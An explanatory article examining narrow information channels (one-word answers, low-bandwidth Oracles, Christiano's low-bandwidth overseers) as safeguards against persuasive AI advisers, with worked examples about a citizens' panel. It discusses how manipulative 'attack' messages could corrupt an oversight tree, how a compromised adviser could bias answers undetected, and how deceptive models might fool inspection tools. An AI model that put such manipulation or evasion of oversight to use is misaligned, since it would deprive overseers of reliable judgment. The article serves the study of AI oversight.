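# Loss of understanding and autonomy behind narrow information channels

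## What is a narrow information channel, and what is it meant to protect?

A narrow information channel limits the amount or kind of information that reaches a person from an AI system or the outside world. The person might receive only a yes or a no, a verdict without the argument for it, one fragment of a larger problem, or text from which another program has removed the suspicious parts. Researchers in advanced AI safety have proposed such channels as a defence against manipulation, because an argument cannot mislead people who never see it.

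The proposal responds to a worry about AI systems that argue much better than the people they advise. Most moral and political questions involve more true and relevant facts than anyone has time to read, so such a system could strongly influence readers without lying, by selecting the facts, their order and the comparisons while appearing only to inform. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) already found a gap in skill, with AI systems shifting people's views on policy questions further than elite competitive debaters did. If an adviser could argue either side of a question convincingly, a reader who is convinced has learned very little about which side is right.

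The narrow channel is meant to protect the way people arrive at their judgments. Philosophers dispute the definition of manipulation, but a workable one is influence that changes a person's judgment in a way the person would reject on reflection. People are usually content to learn that they changed their minds because of a fact they had overlooked, but usually not to learn that they did so because an adviser worked out which anecdote would frighten them most.

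Suppose a government convenes a citizens' panel of twenty people to consider an energy policy that makes power cheaper now but leaves people a century from now to pay for the clean-up. The panel asks an AI adviser whether it is morally permissible to burden future generations in this way. The adviser could write 400 words on what the living owe to the unborn, how rich later generations are likely to be and whether a harm matters less because it is far in the future. The organisers fear that the adviser could use such an answer to persuade the panel of anything, so they restrict it to one word, and it answers "yes".

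### How to measure the width of a channel

The terms "channel" and "bandwidth" come from communication engineering. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Claude Shannon, 1948) defines a channel as the medium that carries a signal from a transmitter to a receiver, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies. In the discussion of AI advice, "channel" also covers the rules about what may pass through it. Bandwidth means a range of frequencies in radio engineering, but here it means how much information a channel can carry, measured in bits.

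A device with two stable positions, such as a switch, can store one bit. Two switches have four possible settings, three have eight, and each further switch doubles the number. So b bits allow at most 2ᵇ different messages, and a channel needs log₂ M bits to pick out one message from a list of M. Shannon's example was the teletype, which has 32 symbols, so each symbol represents five bits.

A yes or no answer carries at most one bit on average, and it carries a full bit only if the receiver thought both answers equally likely beforehand. If the panel is 90 per cent sure that the adviser will answer "yes", the expected information in the reply falls to about 0.47 bits, because the reply usually confirms what the panel expected.

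The same reasoning lets us estimate how much information a prose argument carries. Much of any English text is predictable, and predictable letters add little information. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured this by having a person guess the next letter of a passage from the text before it. In one passage of 129 letters, the guesser was right 89 times. From such experiments, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries on the order of one bit per letter when the reader can use the preceding hundred letters or so. At his average of 4.5 letters per word, a 400-word argument has about 1,800 letters and carries roughly 1,800 bits.

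| What the panel may receive | Possible messages | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 |
| "Yes", "no" or "unsure" | 3 | about 1.6 |
| One sentence from a printed list of 32 | 32 | 5 |
| Twenty yes or no answers in a row | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 400 words of ordinary English | about 10⁵⁴² | about 1,800 |

Language models, which are trained on much the same guessing task, give similar values. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average that works out at 3.7 bits per token. A token is a word fragment of three or four characters, so this agrees with Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) also found values within Shannon's bounds at a hundred characters, though the information per character kept falling slowly as the models were given more of the text,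 up to about ten thousand characters. The estimate holds only for ordinary prose. A sender who could use any string of letters, including nonsense, would have 4.7 bits per letter, or about 8,500 bits in all. None of these corrections matters much compared with the difference between one bit and 1,800 bits.

Engineers usually state a channel's capacity as a rate, in bits per second, but the total over the panel's whole consultation matters more to how well the channel can serve as a safeguard. A panel that asks twenty yes-or-no questions can receive twenty bits, which allows over a million possible sequences of answers, even though each answer carries at most one bit.

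Shannon also deliberately left meaning out of his measure. He held that, for the engineer's problem, all that matters about a message is that it is selected from a set of possible messages. The bit count therefore measures the sender's range of choice, but not the consequences of the choice. If the panel does whatever the adviser recommends, a one-bit recommendation decides the policy for everyone affected by the clean-up.

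### The oracle proposal

The idea of confining an AI system to answering questions is older than today's language models. In *Re: Passive AI* (2005), a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed building an "Oracle", a system whose only task would be to answer questions. He thought it might be easier to specify that kind of goal safely than the goal of remaking the world according to humanity's wishes. He gave the example of telling the system to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using certain circuits and sources of information, and to deliver it as a ten-page print-out. He also said that the people allowed to question the Oracle would be in a very powerful position.

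Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying, had already raised the difficulty that anyone who asks an Oracle for a plan and then carries it out becomes the means by which the machine acts on the world. Restricting the machine to answers prevents it from acting directly, but not from acting through the reader. Ten pages are also a wide channel. At 400 words a page, they hold about 18,000 bits, which is ample room for an argument designed to persuade.

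Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the proposal its first long treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they examined ways to control it. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explicitly limits the machine's answers as well as its actions. It describes a "low-bandwidth Oracle" that may choose only from a fixed list of permitted answers, with a single yes or no as the extreme case.

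### Four ways of narrowing a channel

A fixed list is one way to cap the number of bits. It also lets the organisers of the panel read all 32 permitted sentences before they switch the adviser on, and remove any that they would not want the panel to receive. Nobody could do this for all possible 400-word arguments. The cap also leaves little room for flattery, threats, or an appeal fitted to one reader's fears. Low-bandwidth oversight, a parallel proposal for training AI systems, applies such a cap to the overseer, the person or model of a person whose judgments steer the system.

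The cap removes qualifications as well as flattery. The best answer to the panel's question might be "yes, if people today pay into a fund for the clean-up", or it might be that the policy has two parts and only one is defensible. Neither answer fits into one bit. A longer list of permitted sentences recovers some of this and takes few extra bits, since each one doubles the length of the list, but somebody has to foresee the right sentence and include it. The cap also doesn't make the answer true, because an adviser with two possible replies can still give the wrong one.

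Organisers can instead restrict the kind of information, letting the conclusion through without the reasons. A bare "yes" satisfies both this rule and a cap on the amount of information, but the two restrictions are different. An adviser could send the panel thirty pages of draft regulations without giving a reason for any of them, which would satisfy the rule but exceed a tight cap. "They cannot consent" is a reason, so the rule would block it, though by Shannon's estimate it contains about 17 bits. A rule against reasons keeps out persuasion by argument, which the organisers feared, but it also keeps out the premises. Suppose the adviser's "yes" rests on the assumption that a harm matters less the later it comes. Several members of the panel might reject that assumption at once if they saw it, but the rule prevents them from seeing it.

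Division works differently because it need not reduce the total amount of information. The organisers could cut the 400-word argument into twenty pieces of twenty words and hand one to each member. Each member would receive about 90 bits, while the panel would still receive 1,800. It would be more sensible to divide the argument by subject: one member could check the estimate of the clean-up cost, another the forecast of how rich people will be in a hundred years, and another whether the one figure follows from the other. Researchers use the term "factored cognition" for solving or judging a problem through workers who each see little of the whole. The hope is that a manipulative argument that wins people over gradually will fail if nobody reads more than one step. If a piece does mislead its reader, the other members are unaffected as long as they do not build on what that reader reports.

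But some errors are conflicts between the pieces. The cost estimate may assume that the economy stops growing, while the forecast assumes that it booms. Each looks reasonable to the member who holds it, and only someone who had both would notice the conflict. Even if the panel reaches the right answer this way, its members may not understand it well enough for any of them to explain it to a neighbour.

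The remaining method is to have a trusted system filter what arrives. A second AI reads the adviser's 400 words, deletes or rewrites whatever it classes as manipulative, and passes on the rest. The channel can stay wide, since the panel might receive 390 of the words with their reasons intact. In principle, a personal AI system could screen a citizen's news, messages and advertisements in the same way. The filter removes the manipulation it recognises, but also anything it mistakes for manipulation, such as an honest but upsetting description of life near a neglected waste site. The panel would struggle to notice the mistake because it sees only the filtered text and cannot compare it with the original, so it has to rely on whoever set the filter's standards.

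### Deferring, evaluating and verifying

What a person can do with a conclusion depends on what else came through the channel. To defer is to accept a conclusion because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons for it. A member of the panel who thinks "the adviser has been right before, so I will vote for the policy" is deferring. Deferring is not foolish in itself. Patients defer to doctors and passengers to pilots, often with good evidence that they are reliable. But that evidence is about the source, not the particular question.

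To evaluate is to accept or reject a conclusion by weighing the reasons for it oneself. For example, a member evaluates when she reads that later generations will probably be richer, asks whether that entitles the present generation to pass costs on to them, and decides that it does not. She is still evaluating if she is wrong or if a clever text led her to that conclusion. To evaluate, a person needs reasons, and she must either get them through the channel or supply them herself.

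Verifying a conclusion requires less than understanding it. A person can verify a conclusion by running a test that a false one would probably fail, without knowing why the conclusion is true. For example, suppose an adviser claims that 8,633 is not a prime number and adds the single number 89. Anyone can divide 8,633 by 89, get exactly 97, and be certain that the claim is correct, without knowing how the adviser found the factor. The evidence took fewer than seven bits. A narrow channel can therefore be enough to check an answer, provided that the question has a test of this sort.

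It is much less obvious how to test the panel's "yes". The members could ask the question again in different words, or describe a policy that differs only in some detail that should not matter, and see whether the answer changes. This would expose an adviser that contradicted itself, but not one that was consistently mistaken about what people owe to their descendants.

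## How would an overseer work who may read only a few words at a time?

A citizens' panel that cannot test its adviser's "yes" might appoint an overseer to judge the adviser's work. But if the adviser is more capable than any person, an overseer working alone may not be able to judge it either. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want), proposed iterated amplification to address this problem.

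In this scheme, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, putting those to an AI model and combining its answers. Developers then train the model to imitate what she and the model produced together, and she uses the improved model to take on harder questions in the next round. According to Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), with unlimited data, model size and training time, the model would answer as an enormous tree of people would, in which each person can put questions to the people below. One person might take the cost of the clean-up, for example, and split that into smaller questions. In practice the trained model stands in for nearly all of these people, so the tree consists mostly of copies of the overseer.

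### How one message could corrupt the whole tree

Christiano wanted the copies to be "corrigible", which in *Universality and Security Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) means that they cooperate with whoever is asking by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Some copies would fail to cooperate at random. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Developers can guard against such failures by giving the same question to several copies. If three copies fail independently and the majority decides, at least two have to fail at once, which would happen about three times in a trillion.

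Copies that have all read the same thing do not fail independently. Christiano used "attack" for a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Ten copies who read that argument will all be persuaded by it, so a vote among them does not help. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, added blackmail to the list, along with inputs designed to exploit quirks of human perception or judgment. A corrupted copy can spread the attack by writing it into answers that other copies read. The attack could be hidden in the original question, or one copy could come across it by chance, which becomes more likely as the tree grows.

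Christiano proposed keeping each copy from reading enough to be attacked. Suppose every question has some measurable complexity, and the copies can keep splitting questions until each piece is simpler than the simplest attack that would work on one person. Then no copy would ever read an attack, but the group could still answer questions far more complex than any member could safely read.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagined being asked to pick a question at random. If he would pick question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is −log µ(Q), so a question he would pick one time in 1,024 has a complexity of ten bits. He supposed that half the time he would think of a larger question and pick one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. This makes a sub-question probable, and therefore simple, if many larger questions lead to it. For example, "When did A happen?" could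 come up in working out whether A helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether A was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

If each question produces N sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than its parent question as long as the parent has no more than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions that could have led to that sub-question. With 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so each sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. A sub-question therefore counts as simpler only if its reader would have trouble guessing the parent, and this loss of context makes it safe. Christiano said that this could not be the right definition of complexity, and he expected somebody to find a better one.

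### What the overseer reads

Saunders found two pictures of the overseer in Christiano's writing and named them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth, terms that people have used since. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and may read as much of the material as she has time for, including the results of anything she delegates. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a finite set. This restriction covers both the question she receives and the answers to her sub-questions. She can forward anything else to other copies of herself, but she cannot look at it.

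Suppose the task is to judge whether the adviser's 400-word argument supports its "yes". The process might go like this:

1. The overseer at the top receives the message "Does text A support claim B?", in which A and B are labels on sealed contents. She never sees the argument.
2. She forwards A to another copy and asks for its main claims. That copy cannot open A either, so it has the text cut in half and sends the halves to two more copies.
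3. The cutting goes on until each piece is short enough to belong to the permitted set. A copy at the bottom reads six words and reports that they state a cost.
4. The reports travel back up the tree, either as short permitted messages or as new sealed contents with labels of their own.
5. The overseer at the top asks further copies whether the sealed claims support one another, and then answers "yes" or "no".

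The panel reaches a judgment on an argument that nobody has read in full. The quality of that judgment depends on how well the copies split the task, because none of them could check the judgment against the whole argument.

### How large can the set of messages be?

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions would not contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰. He did not know at what point between these numbers attacks would begin to appear. Saunders converted these figures into more familiar quantities.

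| | 10⁸ messages | 10³⁰ messages |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess | probably safe | probably unsafe |
| Bits | about 27 | about 100 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

Saunders's figure of ten words of typical English works out to less than three bits per word. Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter gives 4.5 bits per word, which would make the limits about six words and 22 words. The panel's question, "Is it morally permissible to burden future generations in this way?", has 56 letters, or roughly 56 bits, which is in the range where Christiano was unsure. The adviser's 400-word argument, at about 1,800 bits, is far more than the amount he thought unsafe.

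The lower figure came from a rough calculation about testing. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. Christiano suspected that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random questions, a range that includes 100 million. He would have been surprised if such a search had found an attack on a careful overseer who had been briefed about the dangers. He had not run the search, so this was an intuition, and the upper figure has even less support.

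Christiano estimated how many random questions one could draw without meeting an attack, whereas Saunders treats the same numbers as sizes of the permitted set. The difference matters because people can read a finite list to the end, while a random sample always leaves some questions untested. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 messages per person per year, 500 people could go through 100 million messages in a year, which is expensive but possible. Going through 10³⁰ messages would take them about 10²² years.

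### Replacing the overseer with a table

If the set of messages is finite, one could record the overseer's response to each one and replace her with the resulting table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a task could be done with such a table, however many lookups it took, should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

The table helps security because inspectors can read it before anyone relies on it and correct any entry in which the overseer responds badly. But it also means that the person contributes only her responses to a list of very short messages. Everything else the system can do has to come from how those responses are combined.

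Nobody knows whether that is enough. Christiano called the simple questions a possible "core" for reasoning. If a large enough group of such limited overseers could become arbitrarily capable, then so could a program that consulted the table often enough. He thought finding a small core would probably require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification worked well, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that people understood, and the same chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans.

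Much of the thinking therefore has to happen before the system runs. Developers can leave a difficult decision to a high-bandwidth overseer, a competent person who reads a good summary of it. Saunders argued that with a low-bandwidth overseer they would have to work out explicitly how to split tasks into tiny steps, and that for philosophical questions they would need an explicit method of doing philosophy. The panel's question of what people owe to their descendants is philosophical, so somebody would have to know in advance how to combine thousands of six-word judgments into an answer.

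Splitting up a task can also go wrong when every step is harmless. Christiano and Saunders both give the example of a system that has to work out what its user wants it to do. It asks what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. The system ends up pursuing an approximate model of the user's values as hard as it can, and the model may be wrong. Neither question is an attack, so inspectors who checked the table one entry at a time would find nothing to correct.

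### Knowledge that works only on the whole

Wei Dai, who took part in the forum discussions of the scheme, pointed out that people know many things they cannot break into steps. A translator who has seen thousands of English phrases with their French equivalents may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a whole new sentence and letting a translation come to her. She cannot use it if she sees only two words at a time.

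Christiano accepted this but proposed to go on splitting tasks anyway, and expected the quality of translation to fall. He wrote that after enough rounds the system might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the system learned to make good use of outside sources, including human experts. But outside sources can carry attacks too, so the system would have to weigh the benefit of consulting them against the risk. Christiano conceded that this did not eliminate the security problem, though it might separate that problem from the problem of training the system.

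Christiano hoped that copies could handle pictures by asking smaller and smaller questions, down to the shade of a single pixel. A commenter on Saunders's article replied that this works only where people can say how the things they are comparing differ. Most of us can tell two similar-looking acquaintances apart in photographs but can't explain from memory how their faces differ, so we could not write the questions.

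Saunders concluded that with a low-bandwidth overseer, humans work out explicitly how to reason and the system learns that, so it does not really learn to reason from humans. This is a serious loss for the panel, because people often recognise manipulation without putting their reasons into words. A reader may distrust an argument because its tone is a little too warm, or because it never mentions the people who live near the waste site. She could not notice either from a six-word piece of the argument. Restricting what the overseer reads therefore protects her from manipulation but also makes it harder for her to detect.

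Some participants thought the change might be an improvement. One commenter expected explicit reasoning with a very large budget to outperform intuition on many kinds of problem, and to be easier to predict. That seems right for arithmetic and perhaps for much of law. But according to a later comment in the same discussion, the individual tasks would be so tiny that the system would need very elaborate theories to connect them, and people might find many of these theories nearly incomprehensible even after much explanation. In that case nobody could follow the reasoning, even though every step would be explicit. Researchers have since run experiments in which each worker saw only a fragment of a task, and these give some idea of how much ability people lose in practice.

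### One answer a day for ten years

The lookup table has one entry for each message, so it can replace the overseer only if she always responds to a given message the same way. An overseer who remembers earlier messages may respond differently when she sees the same message again.

Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser one yes-or-no question a day for ten years. Together the answers can carry about 3,650 bits, twice as much as the adviser's 400-word argument. The number of possible sequences of answers doubles every day. After 27 days there are about 134 million, already more than Christiano's safe figure, and after 100 days more than 10³⁰. After ten years there are about 10¹⁰⁹⁹.

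Inspectors can easily find out how the minister responds to a single "yes" or "no". They cannot find out how she would respond to every possible sequence of messages, which matters because an attack in Christiano's sense is such a sequence. On his figures, the guarantee that somebody could examine every possible input in advance lasts less than four weeks.

The adviser could not send her a persuasive essay in instalments, because she chooses the questions and it can only answer yes or no. She will also have expected many of the answers, so the true total is probably well below 3,650 bits. But the adviser could still push her in one direction for years by settling every close question in favour of it. No single answer would look odd, so checking answers one at a time would miss the pattern.

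The same problem arises much sooner inside the tree. If a copy reads one question and three answers, each from a set of 10⁸ messages, it could have read any of 10³² combinations, which is more than Christiano's unsafe figure. The limit therefore has to cover everything a copy reads, rather than each message separately. Developers can enforce this by discarding the copy after a small task and starting a new one with no memory.

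Nobody can do this with a minister. She could instead accept a lifetime limit on the total, but Christiano's safe figure would allow her about 26 yes-or-no questions. So the security argument for low-bandwidth oversight applies much better to copies of a person inside a training process than to people who take advice through a narrow channel for years.

### Could such a system compete?

Iterated amplification is supposed to produce a system about as capable as some known machine learning method that lacks its safeguards. If the system is much less capable, developers have a reason to use the other method and go without the safeguards. Losing abilities such as translation is therefore a problem for the safety case as well as an inconvenience.

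Saunders became more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work once he understood that it was meant to have a low-bandwidth overseer. He warned that readers might picture high-bandwidth oversight, find it plausible, and then count Christiano's confidence as further evidence, although that confidence was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. But by Saunders's account, Christiano thought that developers might instead be able to keep a high-bandwidth overseer, even an insecure one, if they trained the final system to behave well in the worst case.

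Hubinger was more doubtful, writing in a later forum discussion that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, though it would be nice if it worked. He preferred to deal with strange inputs by filtering them. He also expected the human to drop out of the process fairly early, once the model had learned to split questions by itself. He gave no detailed argument there, and when another participant asked whether anyone had written one up, nobody answered in that exchange.

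Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) suggests another way to get the same kind of guarantee. He observed that one can verify how a system behaves only by testing every input, but can verify a property of its internal mechanism by inspecting the system. Low-bandwidth oversight makes the number of inputs small enough to test. If researchers could inspect the mechanism reliably, they would not need to keep the inputs so narrow. But in his 2020 overview, Hubinger thought it could be very difficult to build inspection tools that a deceptive model could not fool.

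The wider scheme has also met objections that do not depend on bandwidth. Hubinger noted that a tree of people might be unable to reproduce flashes of insight, which would make the approach uncompetitive if hard problems required them. In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky said he could see no concrete setup in which all the parts of Christiano's scheme worked at once. When he raised one difficulty, he found that Christiano's reply answered it but seemed to make others worse.

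One participant in the comments on Saunders's article suggested combining the two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth system, which keeps more of people's ordinary abilities, would design the table for a low-bandwidth one, and people would check the table before using it. Another participant objected that a corrupted high-bandwidth system might hide an attack in the table that would corrupt the people checking it. The reply was that a tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be large enough to produce a good table and still small enough to escape corruption, while a tree of 10²⁰ would not escape it. That is possible, but nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate either number.

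There is no clear sign that anyone has pursued low-bandwidth oversight since 2025. In August 2026 the forum listed 16 posts and comments that linked to Saunders's article, the most recent from February 2022. This is weak evidence, because researchers could have taken up the idea under another name or without linking to the article.

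## If only the conclusion arrives, can a person do anything but defer?

The citizens' panel put a moral question to its adviser and received only the word "yes". Its members can believe the adviser or ignore it, and it is hard to see what else they could do. The worry takes the form of a short argument:

1. To evaluate a conclusion, a person has to weigh reasons for and against it.
2. A channel that carries only the conclusion removes the reasons.
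3. So the person cannot evaluate the conclusion, and her confidence in it can rest only on what she believed beforehand and on how far she trusts the source.
4. To accept a conclusion because one trusts its source is to defer.
5. So if the message changes her mind, it does so because she defers.

The first premise follows from what evaluating means, but a member who hears "yes" can still supply her own reasons. She would then be evaluating the conclusion, although she could not tell whether the adviser's answer rested on the same reasons or on something she would reject. But she can't do this for every question. If the answer depends on how fast waste containers corrode, she probably has no reasons of her own to supply.

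Philosophers also disagree about whether trust in a source is itself evidence for what the source says. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is not. On his view, a patient who believes a diagnosis because her doctor does has evidence that the doctor knows what he is talking about, but learning that he has looked into it does not strengthen the case for the diagnosis. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis", and the calculation below also treats a trusted "yes" as evidence. The argument about narrow channels holds either way because, as Hardwig pointed out, the patient's reasons depend on the doctor's even if we call hers evidence.

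The second premise is true of a bare "yes", but the loss is small if the recipient could not have used the reasons anyway. Hardwig described a layman who has not done the research behind a claim, could not do it, cannot judge whether the evidence is good and may not understand it. He said he was in this position with relativity because he could not read the mathematics. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called a statement "esoteric" if the listener cannot tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if she can. The corrosion rate is esoteric for the panel, but the assumption that later harms matter less is not, so its members lose much more when the channel removes the assumption.

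A listener can also learn something from arguments she cannot assess. Goldman thought that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never replies, this is some evidence that the first expert knows more. He warned that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching. An AI system that can argue either side of a question well would make such evidence nearly worthless, so the panel loses little by missing it.

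The third premise is the most misleading. People can have better or worse grounds for trusting a source, and they can look for more, but the word "trust" suggests something a person either has or lacks.

### How much confidence a "yes" can support

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Before hearing from the adviser, the panel thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the policy is permissible. It expects an honest adviser to answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. But it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has compromised the adviser, and a compromised adviser always says "yes".

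If the policy is permissible, the panel will hear "yes" with probability 0.92, either from an honest adviser who is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or from a compromised one (0.2). If the policy is not permissible, the panel will hear "yes" with probability 0.28, either from an honest adviser who is wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) or from a compromised one (0.2). After a "yes", the panel should therefore be about 77 per cent confident that the policy is permissible (0.92/(0.92 + 0.28)).

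A "no" would be more informative, because only an honest adviser would give it. It would leave a 10 per cent chance that the policy is permissible. After a bare "yes", the panel could not be more than 83 per cent confident that the policy is permissible, even if honest advisers never made mistakes, because the adviser might be compromised and would then say "yes" regardless.

Suppose the panel now reads the adviser's 400-word argument, and its members accept 90 per cent of arguments for true conclusions and 40 per cent of arguments for false ones, whoever wrote them. If they accept this one, the two totals become 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.828 and 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112, and their confidence rises to about 88 per cent. If they reject it, their confidence falls to about 35 per cent. Reading the argument can therefore raise their confidence above the ceiling or make them disbelieve an answer they would otherwise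 have believed.

### When reading the argument adds nothing

The benefit arises only because the panel accepts 90 per cent of arguments for true conclusions and 40 per cent of arguments for false ones. If the adviser can argue for false conclusions so well that the panel accepts 90 per cent of those arguments too, acceptance is no evidence that a conclusion is true, and the panel's confidence should stay at 77 per cent. But a panel that still assumes the 40 per cent rate will raise its confidence to 88 per cent. It will expect about 12 in 100 of the conclusions it accepts to be wrong when about 23 are, so it would have been better off with the single word.

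In a milder version, only a compromised adviser writes such persuasive arguments for false conclusions, while an honest adviser's mistakes still convince the panel only 40 per cent of the time. Accepting the argument then raises confidence from 77 to about 80 per cent, a small gain for reading 400 words from an adviser that may be trying to deceive the reader.

In general, reasons help only if readers accept them more often when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Goldman proved the same condition for a second expert who agrees with a first. If X and Y both believe a claim H, the strength of their combined evidence is

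P(X and Y believe H | H true) / P(X and Y believe H | H false)

and this equals

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)].

The first fraction measures the evidence the listener gets from X alone. If Y is as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals one and Y adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each is as reliable as the guru.

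A panel that reads an argument is in Y's position. If its members would accept the adviser's arguments whether or not they were sound, their agreement only repeats the adviser's view, even though it feels to them like their own judgment. Only experiments can measure the difference between how often real readers accept sound arguments and how often they accept unsound ones.

### Should the adviser's judgment replace one's own?

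The calculation treats the adviser's answer as one piece of evidence among others. Some philosophers think this gives the recipient's own opinion too much weight.

Hardwig held that a rational layman should not make up his own mind when there is good reason to think that experts have an informed opinion on the matter. He may raise objections, but he has to let the expert judge them, and he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. He concluded that either people can know things for which they lack the evidence, or the group knows something that no single member does.

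Hardwig allowed that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer if he thinks the expert is biased, lying, or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves. The panel's 20 per cent suspicion is of this kind. Hardwig also limited his claims to propositions for which there is evidence, and in an earlier article he had treated moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. His view therefore gives the panel a strong reason to accept an honest adviser's estimate of the clean-up cost, but a much less certain reason to accept its moral "yes".

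Linda Zagzebski went further in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She held that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question rather than adding to them, which she called "pre-emption". The person still has the other reasons but no longer weighs them. On her account, this is justified if the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out themselves. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she accepts that even an inanimate object such as a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, so an AI adviser could presumably be one too. She also applies the account to moral beliefs, though she does not think testimony can pass on moral understanding.

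Her main argument comes from Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority in *The Morality of Freedom*. For example, suppose the adviser gets 90 of a hundred yes-or-no questions right, the panel gets 60 working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the adviser will be right on 36 of those. If the panel always follows the adviser, it scores 90. If it insists on its own view in half the disagreements, chosen without regard to who is right, it scores 75. Raz concluded that people can match a better judge only by letting that judge's view pre-empt their own.

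Zagzebski supported this with experiments on guessing. When a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red light flashes the rest of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green only 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62 per cent of the time.

By her standard, the panel should probably adopt the "yes". In the example, the adviser is right 82 per cent of the time, even allowing for the chance that someone has compromised it. The panel would be right only 60 per cent of the time on its own, so it does better to believe the adviser.

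Jennifer Lackey rejects pre-emption in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), replying that the rats' results do not depend on ignoring other reasons. A person who weighed everything, but gave the expert so much weight that the expert always won, would score just as well. That person could also do better by following the expert except when certain that the expert is wrong. In the example of a hundred questions, a panel that overruled the adviser six times and was right four times would score 92. So the rule "always follow the adviser" is best only for people who cannot recognise any of its mistakes.

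The two sides also disagree about what to do when an authority says something outrageous. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient trusts her own belief about the pills more than she trusts the doctor. Lackey objects that the patient can only recognise the advice as outrageous by comparing it with other things she knows, which means weighing it. A narrow channel makes this safeguard much less useful. The adviser's "yes" may rest on the premise that people who do not yet exist have no moral importance. Many members would find that premise outrageous, but they see only the "yes", which looks reasonable.

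Lackey's alternative is to treat an expert as an adviser, whose testimony people weigh along with everything else they know. A member who, for reasons of her own, began with 20 per cent confidence that the policy was permissible would rise to 45 per cent after the "yes", and could still reasonably vote against it. One who began at 80 per cent would rise to 93 per cent. Under pre-emption, both should set those starting points aside.

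But Lackey also expects an adviser to give reasons, explain them and answer questions. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague has only a moment to tell her, before she sees a patient, that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The colleague doesn't mention the test results, and Matilda passes the diagnosis on to the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis is true, but thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer any questions about it. A panel that received only a "yes" would be in the same position when it reported to the public.

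Lackey also argues that someone who has relied completely on an authority has little to fall back on if they later lose faith in it, because they may have missed years of chances to gather evidence and hear opposing views. If the panel discovered after ten years of one-word answers that someone had compromised the adviser, it would have to start almost from the beginning.

Zagzebski's theory has its own difficulty with one-bit channels. Arnon Keren, who shares her view that authorities give pre-emptive reasons, pointed out that people can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, and that suspending judgment may sometimes be better when they disagree with an expert. Zagzebski answered that the expert has the same three options and can say that the evidence is inconclusive. An adviser limited to "yes" and "no" cannot say this, so it has to present even a guess as an answer. Allowing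 it to answer "unsure" would solve the problem.

Weighing seems the better policy for the panel because it gives a trusted adviser a great deal of influence while still letting members allow for the chance that someone has compromised the adviser. Raz's argument is still a useful warning, because people who think they are weighing an expert's opinion may just be keeping their own.

### What the panel can check without the reasons

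Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party assessments of the experts, signs of bias, and past track records. A channel that carries only the conclusion removes the arguments, but the layperson can still look for the other four.

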